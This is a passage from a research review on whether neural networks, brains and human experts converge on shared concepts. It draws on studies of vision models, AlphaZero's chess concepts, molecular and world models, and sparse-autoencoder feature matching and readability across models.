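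Most studies use a network's features to predict brain activity. Chen and Bonner did the reverse, which better tests whether shared features are human ones because it shows whether each of the network's features is present in brain activity.

Most dimensions scored near zero on both measures. A small minority scored high on both, and very few were present in the brain but missing from other networks. The two scores correlated at 0.61 to 0.68 for networks that differed in their starting weights, architecture or task. Some of this correlation arises because universal dimensions tend to account for more of the variation in a network's activity. Adjusting for that lowered the correlations to between 0.29 and 0.40, which is still clear evidence of a link.

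The pattern held across nine networks with the same design but trained on different tasks, including rotation and jigsaw puzzles. This is compatible with the large effect of the training objective on human-likeness if most objectives produce some of the same human features but give them different weights or add different numbers of other features.

Chen and Bonner also found that they could reduce each network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions with little effect on its similarity to the brain. One reader, in a short LessWrong post also titled *universal dimensions of visual representation*, considered the paper among the strongest evidence yet for the natural abstraction hypothesis. The paper is strong evidence that networks and brains share dimensions that don't depend on a network's particular design, but weaker evidence that they share concepts, because visual cortex also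 responds to edges, textures and colours, and the universal dimensions appeared in early layers as well as late ones.

Ten dimensions may be enough to reproduce the broad layout that networks and people share, but they leave out most of the detail that people share with one another. A comparison of similarities depends mostly on the few dimensions along which activity varies most, so a network can score about as well without the others. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that different people's brain responses, once aligned, share dimensions across nearly four orders of magnitude, which means thousands of dimensions.

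### Whether unshared features are mistakes

In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) argue that many unshared features are useful adaptations. Defenders of convergence often treat these features as errors that better models will lose. "Umwelt" is a biologist's term for the part of the world that an animal can sense and act on. Bees see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people cannot, and Bosch and colleagues doubt that a bee with a larger brain and more data would develop human representations. Like Kulveit, they expect systems to share features only as far as their circumstances overlap. In their view, a network that identifies dog breeds and one that detects tumours have different features because they do different jobs, and neither is a worse model of the world.

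The idea that unshared features are adaptations to different circumstances is convincing for bees and narrow networks, but less so for many of the unshared features that Chen and Bonner found. In one of their groups, 20 networks had the same architecture, task and training images, and differed only in their random starting weights. Most dimensions in these networks were still unique to one network. These differences cannot be adaptations, because the networks' circumstances were the same. Chen and Bonner suggest that they could be leftovers from the starting weights or different solutions that training happened to find.

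Leftovers would be fairly harmless to the hypothesis, but useful features that people lack would count against the unique-set reading. Researchers could test which kind a model-specific dimension is by removing it and measuring whether the model gets worse at its task. Mahner and colleagues found that these dimensions contribute as much to similarity, but this doesn't settle the question, because a feature can affect similarity without helping the model do anything.

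### Agreement beyond clear photographs

All these comparisons use ordinary photographs, and two systems can agree on those while ignoring different changes to them. A system is invariant to a change if it ignores that change. People recognise a dog wherever it stands in the picture, so human recognition is largely invariant to position. In the work of Salvatore and colleagues, ordinary classifiers labelled noise images as cats, which shows that networks have very different invariances from people.

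A shared dimension could have the same weakness. The "food" dimension might respond to food in every photograph in THINGS and also to patterns that no person would connect with food. To check, researchers could start from noise and adjust it until its values on a model's universal dimensions matched those of a real photograph. If people could recognise the result, the shared dimensions would match human concepts much more deeply than the present evidence shows.

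Two observers who label clear photographs correctly will agree whatever features they use, but their mistakes on difficult images can reveal which features each one relies on. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, compared people and models on blurred, faded, filtered or otherwise distorted photographs. They grouped the distortions by how much each reduced human accuracy, so that they could compare observers at the same level of difficulty.

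One of their measures, error consistency, is high if two observers fail on the same images more often than their accuracies alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the fraction of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the fraction expected by chance. Two observers who are each right on 80 per cent of images would match on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 per cent, if their mistakes were unrelated. If they actually match on 84 per cent, their error consistency is 0.16 / 0.32, or 0.5.

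On moderately difficult images, people's errors were more consistent with one another's than with models' for every type of distortion. This mostly held on harder images, though the gap narrowed for blurred ones. Models trained on both images and text were the most consistently human-like. Xu and colleagues conclude that the features people rely on overlap more with other people's than with models'.

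Models did better on their other measure, which counts how often two observers choose the same wrong label when both are wrong. On moderately difficult images, several models came close to the human level. So models may fail on different images from people but confuse similar categories when they do fail. That would be fairly good for the hypothesis, because the categories a system confuses depend on how it arranges its concepts, while failing to recognize a blurred dog may only reflect how it processes the image. The gap that Reznik and colleagues found between people and robust classifiers is harder to explain this way, because the pictures in that study were object-like.

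### Which humans

Human-likeness scores usually treat people as a single group, and the monkey results show one problem with this. If universal dimensions predict the activity of monkey neurons, they cannot all be specific to human thought. The match is then evidence that models converge with primate vision more than with human concepts.

*Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* (Wenjie, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 networks with macaques, US adults and children, and Tsimane' people, an indigenous group in the Bolivian Amazon. In each of three tasks, the participants or networks chose the option that best matched a sample. The tasks were increasingly abstract, involving first the look and meaning of pictures, then the regularity of shapes, and then relations between things.

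As the tasks became more abstract, the networks' and monkeys' choices both moved further from those of human adults. Yet the networks' internal similarities shared structure with every human group. Wenjie and colleagues suggest that networks which fail to behave like adults may resemble earlier stages of development or evolution. If so, a low score against adults might mean that a network has only some of the human abstractions, and better networks could acquire the rest. Scale affected how well networks matched people, but so did architecture, training method and the use of language, so capability is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

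Differences between groups of primates can also be smaller than they look. An earlier study found that people, but not baboons, detect an odd shape more easily when regular shapes are involved. The researchers proposed that only humans encode shapes by properties such as right angles and parallel sides. In *Continuity in geometric intuition between humans and monkeys*, Li, Boni and colleagues (2026) reanalysed those results and ran a new matching task. They estimated how strongly such properties predicted each group's choices, after controlling for visual features from a network modelled on the primate brain.

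| | Odd-shape task | Matching task |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 1.06 (Himba, Namibia) | 0.51 (Tsimane') |
| Preschool children | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| Monkeys | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The groups overlapped, and monkeys used the geometric properties too. When Li and colleagues rotated the shapes, the weight on these properties in the matching task rose from 0.50 to 1.40 for monkeys and from 0.89 to 2.32 for children. Task demands changed the measured representation more than species did, much as a network's objective can change how human-like its representations are.

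Monkeys use right angles and symmetry without being taught geometry, which gives some support to the idea that these are natural abstractions. But monkeys and people inherited similar visual systems from a common ancestor, so their agreement reflects shared ancestry more than independent discovery.

People also differ in ways that have little to do with age or schooling. Bosch and colleagues point out that languages divide meanings differently, that some people are colour-blind, and that experience with reading, cars or Pokémon can change how the brain responds to images. An average over these people may include distinctions that many of them don't make.

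Researchers could test human-compatibility more easily if they separated the concepts that most human groups share from those that depend on a particular language or expertise. Universal dimensions should match the widely shared concepts best if models and people agree because of the world's structure. If they agree mainly because the models were trained on human-made data, the dimensions should match the concepts of the groups that took the photographs and wrote the captions.

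## Systems that learn without human data or surpass human skill

Human-made training data could be the whole reason that models resemble people. Nearly every network in the comparisons so far learned from images that people chose to take or text that people chose to write, and many also learned from human labels. Such a network would learn human categories even if nothing in the world favoured them, just as a model trained on star charts would learn the constellations.

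Human-likeness may therefore be high because the world led people and networks to the same concepts independently, or because people formed the concepts for their own reasons and passed them on through the data. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) raised this problem about the human-like features already found in image and language networks, and added that none of those networks was better than people at its task.

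To separate the two explanations, researchers need a learner that has never received human examples, labels or ratings, and whose objective doesn't reward human categories. They also need to define the human concepts before they look inside the network, because otherwise they may read familiar ideas into what they find. The learner has to be good at something people are good at, so that there are human concepts to compare with its own. To test beyond human skill, it has to be better than people at that task. Ideally, it would also learn about a world that people didn't design. No study yet meets all these conditions.

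### Chess without human games

AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that plays chess and two other board games, comes closest to learning without human data. It received the rules but no human games. Its network takes in a chess position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses those outputs to explore possible continuations. The network starts with random weights and learns from games the system plays against itself, training to predict the moves the search chose and the results of the games. With its search, AlphaZero plays better than any person.

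The journal version of the work, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), looked for human concepts at 20 depths in the network and at many points during a million steps of training. Some of the definitions came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose rules for scoring a position encode human expertise. The researchers wrote another 116 themselves, such as whether a pawn is pinned to its king. For each concept they fitted a probe, a weighted sum of the network's activity $z$ that estimates the concept's value:

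$$\hat{c} = w^\top z + b$$

A penalty kept most of the weights at zero so that the probe could compute little on its own. Each probe was fitted on up to 100,000 positions and tested on others.

Most concepts were hard to read from the network until about 32,000 steps, after which the probes improved quickly. From 64,000 steps onwards, a probe halfway through the network explained more than three-quarters of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. McGrath and colleagues also measured how much each kind of piece contributed to the network's estimate of who would win, and the values settled close to those chess teachers give beginners.

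AlphaZero cannot have learned these concepts from human games, so the result is better evidence for human-compatibility than any result from models trained on photographs. It also supports convergence, because AlphaZero and people both arrived at ideas like king safety and mobility despite learning very differently. Over five centuries of recorded games, people started with one favourite opening move and slowly added others, while AlphaZero began with all twenty possible first moves and narrowed them down.

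However, chess is a human invention. The network receives a separate grid for each kind of piece, so its input already identifies the queens, but not king safety. A probe can also succeed by detecting something that merely correlates with the concept, and its success doesn't show that the network uses the concept to choose moves.

Some human concepts became harder to read from AlphaZero's network as it grew stronger. Stockfish's score for threats became easier to read and then harder. After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's score for material (the worth of the pieces on each side) also became less readable from the later layers. This looks like a small version of Olah's curve, but these scores are one program's judgments. In the 2021 version of their paper, McGrath and colleagues found that the plain difference in piece counts became easier to read with training and depth. AlphaZero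 also beats the generation of programs that Stockfish 8 belongs to, so its network may value threats and material differently from Stockfish, or it may keep the information in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

Some of the disagreement between AlphaZero and Stockfish comes from how they use search. The researchers looked at the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In all 12 where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's search handles such exchanges, so its score doesn't need to reflect them, but AlphaZero's network has to account for them because its search may stop halfway through one.

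Comparing training runs is another way to check for convergence. In a second run, the concepts developed in much the same way as in the first. But four runs differed on Black's third move in the Ruy Lopez, a popular opening. Two gave one move about 90 per cent of the probability, and two gave another move nearly as much. Experts now consider the two moves equally good. As the natural abstraction hypothesis would predict, the runs agreed on concepts that help to win and differed on a choice that hardly matters.

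In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues later probed a different chess network, a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. Probes for six human concepts, including control of the centre, were up to 85 per cent accurate in the early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent accurate by the fifteenth of 18 layers. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The researchers conclude that the model becomes less human-like as it becomes more capable, but they compared layers of one network, not weaker networks with stronger ones. The last layers only have to produce a move, so they can drop a description of the board that earlier layers needed.

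### Concepts that people lacked

Probes can find only concepts that researchers already have. McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of the patterns in AlphaZero's later layers. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched those layers for concepts that people didn't have.

They started from plans. In a given position, AlphaZero's search prefers one sequence of moves and rejects others. If a concept motivates the preferred sequence, it should be more active along that sequence than along a rejected one. Writing $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ for the network's activity at step $t$ of the two sequences, they looked for the sparsest direction $v$ that satisfies this:

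$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^{+} \ge v^\top z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every } t$$

To find concepts that AlphaZero learned late in training, they used only positions where two late versions of it disagreed about the best move.

Most of the resulting directions were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first tested whether another learner could pick up the concept. They took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The second tested whether the concept was novel. They ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network, then kept a concept only if it could be rebuilt more accurately from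 the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in the grandmasters' games. This removed 27 per cent of the remaining concepts.

The novelty filter measures whether a concept is typical of human play, which isn't quite the same as whether people have the concept. At one late layer, AlphaZero's games also produced activity that spanned only slightly more dimensions than human games did (8,269 compared with 7,857). By this rough measure, the two sets of games are similarly rich, although they could still differ in content.

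Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each solved puzzles, studied AlphaZero's continuations for them, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
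| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 to 47 per cent. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the natural move was to develop a bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero first sent the bishop further forward, which tempted Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the same central square. This seemingly pointless detour made the pawn advance, which weakened the black king enough that White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and have the better position. Without that advance, the sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward.

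The study is small, as Schut and colleagues stress, and the average gain was less than one puzzle per concept. They report a standard error of 0.12 puzzles for that gain, but the individual results (eight rises, three ties and two falls) imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement is probably still real, but it is less certain than the reported error suggests. Its cause is harder to determine, because grandmasters might simply have looked for stranger moves after seeing AlphaZero's answers. Schut and colleagues think players of this standard are less prone to that, but no grandmaster studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles for comparison. The AI student improved much less when trained on unrelated positions, which suggests that the concepts have content of their own.

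These results count against the idea that strong players all end up with the same complete set of concepts, unless the world's best players hadn't finished learning. They fit the limited-stock reading well, because the new ideas were mostly unfamiliar combinations of familiar ones, such as provoking a weakness and sacrificing material, and people made some progress with them after a few examples.

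### Molecules and materials

Evidence from molecules avoids one weakness of the chess evidence, which is that humans invented the rules of chess. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models. Some took the positions of atoms as input, and others took protein sequences, protein structures or text codes for molecules. A few were ordinary language models.

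Among models that predict the energy of a material, the more accurate ones were more similar to the most accurate one, a large model called UMA Medium. Models that read text codes also resembled models that read atomic positions, more closely than any language model had resembled a vision model in Huh and colleagues' work. This is because the test molecules were close to their lowest-energy shapes, so the text code for a molecule contained nearly all the relevant information about its structure. Huh and colleagues' derivation considers the case where both views identify the same event, and the text codes and atomic positions come much closer to this case than captions and photographs do.

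The representations were also simple. Each is a long list of numbers, but about five independent quantities were enough to describe how the representations varied across small molecules, and about ten across more varied materials. These counts were similar for models with different designs. We would expect these results if abstractability holds, but also if the small molecules in the dataset don't differ much.

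Shared training data may explain part of the convergence. Models of different designs trained on the same data resembled each other more than models of the same design trained on different data. UMA Medium was trained on the collection of materials that Edamadaka and colleagues used for the comparison, so other models trained on that collection should both predict it well and resemble UMA Medium. But even among models with the same design and training data, the larger and more accurate ones resembled UMA Medium more, so shared data is probably not the whole explanation.

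Similarity between models' representations was a poor sign of accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. Edamadaka and colleagues tested materials models on larger and more complex molecules than those in their training data. Nearly all the models did badly, yet they represented almost the same information. Like the language models that were most alike on problems they got wrong, these models were similar because they all missed the same information. Conversely, MACE-OFF, a small model, predicted small molecules well, but its representations differed from those of the other accurate models.

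These models depend much less on human categories than vision models do, but human choices still shape them. Scientists decided which molecules and materials to include and invented the text codes. The energies come from density functional theory, an approximate way of doing quantum calculations, so accurate models may partly be converging on the approximation. Still, there is no obvious way for calculated energies to introduce everyday human concepts.

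The study therefore tests convergence and, to a lesser extent, abstractability. It doesn't test human-compatibility, because it doesn't compare the models' features with chemists' concepts. Probes like those used on AlphaZero could check whether a model trained only on atomic positions and energies represents acidity or a type of bond, which would be a cleaner test than chess.

### World models

A world model predicts how its surroundings will change after an action. This task is closer to the kind of prediction that the theory of natural latents assumes than labelling photographs is. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained such models on five simulated tasks, including steering through a maze, pushing a block and moving a rope. Each model had a frozen vision network that turned images into numbers and a new predictor that learned to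 predict what would come next. The predictors had the same basic design, but the vision networks differed.

Over ten passes through the training data, predictors attached to two quite different vision networks, SigLIP and MAE, mostly grew more like a reference predictor attached to a third, DINOv2. Their similarity to the reference usually dropped when training began and then recovered, often while each predictor became less like its own vision network, which suggests they had not simply copied a similarity already present in the vision networks. With longer training, similarity to the reference sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes levelled off.

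Only the predictor attached to ResNet, an older kind of vision network, remained unlike the reference throughout. It was also the worst planner on most tasks, which might explain some of the difference, but capability alone did not bring convergence in the maze, where it planned about as well as the larger versions of DINOv2.

The researchers also joined the first half of one predictor to the second half of another through a small trained adapter. In the maze, the combined models succeeded 72 to 90 per cent of the time. In a harder task with a wall, combinations of DINOv2 and SigLIP succeeded a little over 60 per cent of the time, but those that began with MAE almost never did. Some predictors evidently share usable information about how the world changes, but a similar score on neighbours does not guarantee this.

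These results are evidence about convergence among predictors with the same design, objective and simulated experience. Human data is still a confound, because the vision networks had already been trained on images that people collected. A version with vision networks trained from scratch in the simulation would be more informative.

### Proofs that machines found

AI systems have also surpassed human skill in mathematics, but the evidence concerns what they produce, not how they represent it. The Jacobian conjecture is a long-standing claim about when a map built from polynomials has an inverse of the same kind. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), by the mathematician Terence Tao, explains for human readers a counterexample found with the AI model Fable, which disproves the conjecture in three or more dimensions. Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely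 quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The first release was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It was far too long for anyone to read, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reported that computer checks also confirmed a later version of 76,000 lines.

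Neither result tests any of the three claims directly. Fable and Claude learned from human writing, so the human-data confound fully applies. A system could also reach a readable proof through unreadable internal steps, or an unreadable proof by applying familiar ideas at enormous length.

### Concepts that people could not learn

Olah expected concepts beyond human level to be crisp but alien. A concept can be alien because people happen not to have it, or because they could not learn it even with good teaching. AlphaZero provides reasonable evidence that concepts of the first kind exist. Concepts of the second kind would be a much bigger problem for the natural abstraction hypothesis, and for anyone hoping to understand systems that have them, but there is no good evidence for them yet.

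Grandmasters did not improve on five of the 13 concepts, but four puzzles before and four after are too few to tell whether those five were harder to learn. If every concept were equally learnable, and the true chance of solving a puzzle rose from 25 to 47 per cent for each, luck alone would still hide the improvement on about 38 per cent of concepts, or five out of 13.

The unexplained patterns in AlphaZero's later layers are also weak evidence of alien concepts, since they might instead be mixtures of ordinary concepts or intermediate steps in a calculation. Superhuman play does not require superhuman concepts either. AlphaZero examines far more positions than a person can, so part of its advantage may come from applying familiar concepts to more positions.

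Grandmasters and an AI student could instead study the same concept for weeks, using hundreds of puzzles, while a comparison group worked on unrelated puzzles. If the student learned quickly and the grandmasters never improved, the concept might well be one that people cannot learn.

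## What follows for interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a model computes in terms that people understand. Convergence would let them apply findings from one model to the next, because the same features would recur. Human-compatibility would let them name the features they find. Researchers would have to learn a feature that nobody could describe, but only once if every model had it. They could easily name a feature that made sense to people, but if it existed in only one model, they would have to start again with the next release.

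Starting again takes a lot of work. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) points out that the feature lists for one family of models contain millions of entries that need descriptions.

### Matching features across models

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers usually compare features extracted with a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activity from a long list of features, using only a few at a time. Because so few are active at once, each feature tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as the names of months.

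*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of features in pairs of language models. The researchers ran the same text through both models and matched each feature in one with the feature in the other whose activity correlated with it best. They then dropped poor matches, such as pairs that responded to punctuation and pairs whose features shared none of their five most activating words. Typically about 20 per cent of pairs remained.

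The surviving features were arranged similarly in both models. Between a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and a middle layer of the larger Gemma-2-9B, a similarity score based on fitted linear maps reached 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. A score based on raw distances between features was much lower, at 0.195, but still above the near-zero score for random pairings. In the odd-one-out work with people, agreement was also higher when measured with fitted maps than with raw similarity.

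As a further control, Lan and colleagues trained autoencoders on a network with random weights. Only 1 per cent of the pairs between its features and those of the trained network survived. The advantage of trained networks is probably real but much smaller than the apparent twentyfold difference, because the autoencoders in this test had seen far less text than most of the others. In other experiments, autoencoders with so little training kept only 2 to 4 per cent of pairs on average.

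Part of the mismatch between models comes from the autoencoders themselves. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model and the same text, changing only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if the weights that detect it and the weights that write it back both had close counterparts in the other autoencoder. The two autoencoders shared 42 per cent of their features for Pythia 160M, a small model, and 30 per cent for Llama 3 8B. Even among nine autoencoders for Pythia 160M, about 35 per cent of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

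These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 20 per cent that Lan and colleagues kept, because the matching rules differ. But if a method misses more than half of its own features when run again on the same model, its failure to find a feature in a second model is weak evidence that the feature is missing. The result also makes it hard to treat any one list of features as the model's true set of concepts. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating such a list as one useful way to divide up the model's activity.

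Newer methods train one autoencoder for several models, which avoids having to match separate lists of features. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) did this for three vision models, one trained with labels, one with captions and one on images alone. At each training step, the autoencoder had to reconstruct the activity of all three models from the features active in one. Of the 6,144 features, more than 1,000 were active about equally often in every model. The hundred or so most important features for each model were active in all three at once 50 to 80 per cent of the time.

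Joint training could itself create agreement between models, so Thasarathan and colleagues also trained a separate autoencoder for each model. Between 23 and 38 per cent of the joint features had a reasonably close match in the separate autoencoders, while none of a set of random directions did. This rules out luck, but random directions are a weak control. A better comparison would be two ordinary autoencoders trained on the same model, and Paulo and Belrose's results suggest that those would not match very well either.

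Thasarathan and colleagues found that widely shared features also mattered more for reconstructing the models' activity. Some of that link is built in, because a feature that is rarely active cannot score high on either measure. They also found features that only DINOv2, the model trained on images alone, seemed to use, including features for lines that converge in the distance and for camera tilt. These carry real information about a scene, so not every unshared feature is noise.

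Ognev and colleagues built a shared list of features for four language models from different developers, each with about a billion parameters. The shared list explained 96.6 per cent as much of the variation in the models' activity as four separate lists did. When each model independently selected 128 features for the same piece of text, the four selections had about 59 features in common. The strengths of the shared features correlated 1.8 times as highly across models as those of features matched after separate training.

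Because the training rewarded this kind of agreement, a better test is whether the list works for a model that wasn't used to create it. Ognev and colleagues froze the list of features and attached Qwen3.5-2B, which has a substantially different design. The frozen list explained 97 per cent as much of its activity as a list made for it. On six features they checked closely, the new model also responded to the same contexts as the original four models.

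*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports a similar result for another set of language models. For each input, the overlap between any two models' 32 most active features was equivalent to sharing about 24 of them. The overlap was just as high for a model that the autoencoder was not trained on.

In both projects, developers trained a translator to connect each new model to the shared list. The results therefore show that the new model contains the information the list requires, as we would expect of good predictors under the theory of natural latents. They don't show that the model would divide the information in the same way on its own. Knowing that the information is present may be enough for a researcher who wants to reuse labels.

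### Reading carries over better than control

A label that describes when a feature is active may not describe what the feature does. Ognev and colleagues scored labels on how clearly they distinguished text that activates a feature from text that doesn't, and on whether changing the feature changed the model's output as the label suggested. Clarity scores for the same feature correlated at about 0.93 across models, but scores for its effect on output correlated at only 0.37, so models can evidently share a feature and use it differently.

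Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out another difficulty, which is that "the same feature" can mean different mathematical objects. Suppose that an invertible linear map $A$ turns one model's activity $h$ into another's:

$$h' = Ah$$

A steering vector $v$, which researchers add to the activity to change behaviour, and a probe $w$, which they use to read a property from it, then have to change in different ways:

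$$v' = Av, \qquad w' = A^{-\top}w$$

If the second model stretches one direction to twice its length, a steering vector along that direction must double, while a probe along it must halve to give the same reading. The two transform in the same way only when $A$ preserves lengths and angles. A researcher who has transferred a probe for "refusal" to a new model therefore still has to test whether steering works there.

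### Readability and scale

If learners move towards human concepts as they become more capable, their features should become easier for people to interpret. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this on 767 units from nine vision models. Participants saw images that strongly activated a unit and images that barely did, then picked which of two new images would activate it more. Across more than 130,000 responses, units were no easier to interpret in larger models or in models trained on larger datasets. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest one tested. GoogLeNet is also known as InceptionV1, which Olah had found unusually readable.

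Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in this test in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They repeated it for two of the models but replaced the strongly activating images with ones that revealed almost nothing about the unit. People scored 60 per cent for ResNet-50 and 54 per cent for ViT-B/32 rather than the expected 50 per cent, presumably by working out what the unit did not respond to. Allowing for this reverses the order of the two models, so small differences in the 2023 results mean little.

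Colin and colleagues designed a new test around features from sparse autoencoders. Each participant studied images that activated a feature, with heatmaps showing where, and then either clicked on the place in a new photograph where the feature should appear or described the feature in words. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people. In the clicking task, 50 represents chance:

| Model | Trained on | Clicking score | Confidence when describing (1–5) |
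|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labels | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and captions | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and captions | 71.4 | 3.38 |

The four general-purpose models at the bottom were all harder to interpret than ViT-B, the older classifier of the same size. Some of that gap may exist because Colin and colleagues chose the features that mattered most for assigning photographs to ImageNet categories. That choice favours models trained only to predict those human labels.

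Colin and colleagues conclude that readability is unrelated to capability, because no correlation with task performance was significant. That conclusion is too strong for a sample of six models, in which a correlation must exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to be significant. The correlations for labelling photographs and outlining objects ranged from −0.48 to −0.77. If they held up in a larger sample, they would mean that readability declines considerably as capability increases. The results make it unlikely that readability rises strongly with capability, but they can't show whether it stays flat or falls.

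Readability did track how well a model's broad similarities matched human judgments on THINGS, with a correlation of 0.84 for the clicking task. It had no clear link to agreement on fine distinctions. This result also comes from only six models, but it fits the finding that changing the training objective mainly affected the broad layout of concepts. The correlation suggests that human-likeness has practical value for interpretability. Features confined to a small part of the image were also easier to read, and DINOv3, whose training encourages such features, did much better than DINOv2.

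*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) supports the same conclusion using a different measure. It compared eleven networks by how well heatmaps of their important pixels matched the object in the picture, and larger networks did not reliably do better.

For language models, the evidence on scale is much weaker because researchers usually have another language model write and score the feature labels. According to *FADE* (2025), more capable labelling models write better descriptions, so scores can rise without any change in the features. Larger autoencoders may also divide concepts more finely, so that a slightly wrong description fails completely. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in automated scores to choices in the labelling process. A fair comparison of small and large language models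 would have to hold the labelling model, the autoencoder size and the rest of the labelling process constant.

### Why successful labels overstate human-compatibility

People and language models can describe a feature only by using concepts they already have. Features that match a human word get clear labels and appear as examples in papers, while the rest get little attention. A reader who sees only the examples will conclude that the model thinks in human terms, even if the named features are a small minority.

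The same selection can affect the statistics. *ScopeSAE* (2026) calculates its readability score from 100 features drawn at random from those that had already passed an interpretability filter. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that produces more low-scoring and more high-scoring features, and has the best average once some of the low-scoring ones are left out. Leaving those out may be sensible for someone who wants a useful list, but the resulting average isn't evidence about the whole model.

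The discarded part can be large. When Ognev and colleagues made a separate feature list for each of the four models, only 4 to 10 per cent of labels passed a strict test of clarity. Those that passed had an average clarity above 0.95 out of 1, but the cut-off of 0.9 guaranteed a high average.

The labeller may have described the other 90 per cent or more badly, so we also can't conclude that they are alien. When Ognev and colleagues wrote a separate label for each model's version of a shared feature, instead of one label for all four, the share that passed rose from about 11 to 22 per cent. Paulo and Belrose also found clear meanings for many features that appeared in only one autoencoder, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

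Feeling that you understand a feature isn't enough to show that you do. In Colin and colleagues' study, people were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, but those features had the lowest clicking score and people agreed least about what they meant. A good label should let someone else predict where the feature will be active in new material.

Even that test needs a control, because readable features can come from the data. Lan and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoders trained on language models with random weights produced features that looked about as readable as those from trained models. Many of these features responded to single words, and such features are easy to label whether or not the model has learned anything. Researchers should therefore also run the whole labelling process on an untrained network and count only the trained network's improvement over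 it.

The most useful control is to measure how much of the model's behaviour the named features explain. A researcher replaces the activity in one layer with the part that those features rebuild, and measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. If $L$ is the prediction error, the share recovered is

$$R = \frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{named}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

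where $L_{\text{removed}}$ is the error when the layer always outputs its average activity. With invented numbers, suppose the error is 3 for the intact model, 8 with the layer's information removed, 3.2 with every feature in place and 6 with only the named ones. The full list then recovers 96 per cent of the performance, but the named features recover only 40 per cent.

Ognev and colleagues report about 96 per cent for their shared list, but that figure includes all the features, whether or not anyone could label them. Repeating the measurement with only the clearly labelled features, and using an equally large random set as a baseline, would be a much better test of human-compatibility. This matters because, in the comparison of 162 vision models, the features that people could not interpret contributed about as much to the models' similarity judgments as those they could.

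### Finding concepts, learning them or training them in

If there is a unique set of natural abstractions and people have it, researchers can start from a list of human concepts and look for each one. Ognev and colleagues tried this with 13 families of concepts from earlier interpretability work. They wrote pairs of texts that differed in the concept and accepted a feature only if it responded correctly in all four models and its strongest responses to new text confirmed its meaning. Most candidate features failed these tests. One of the six features they report responded to the same kind of evaluation in two languages.

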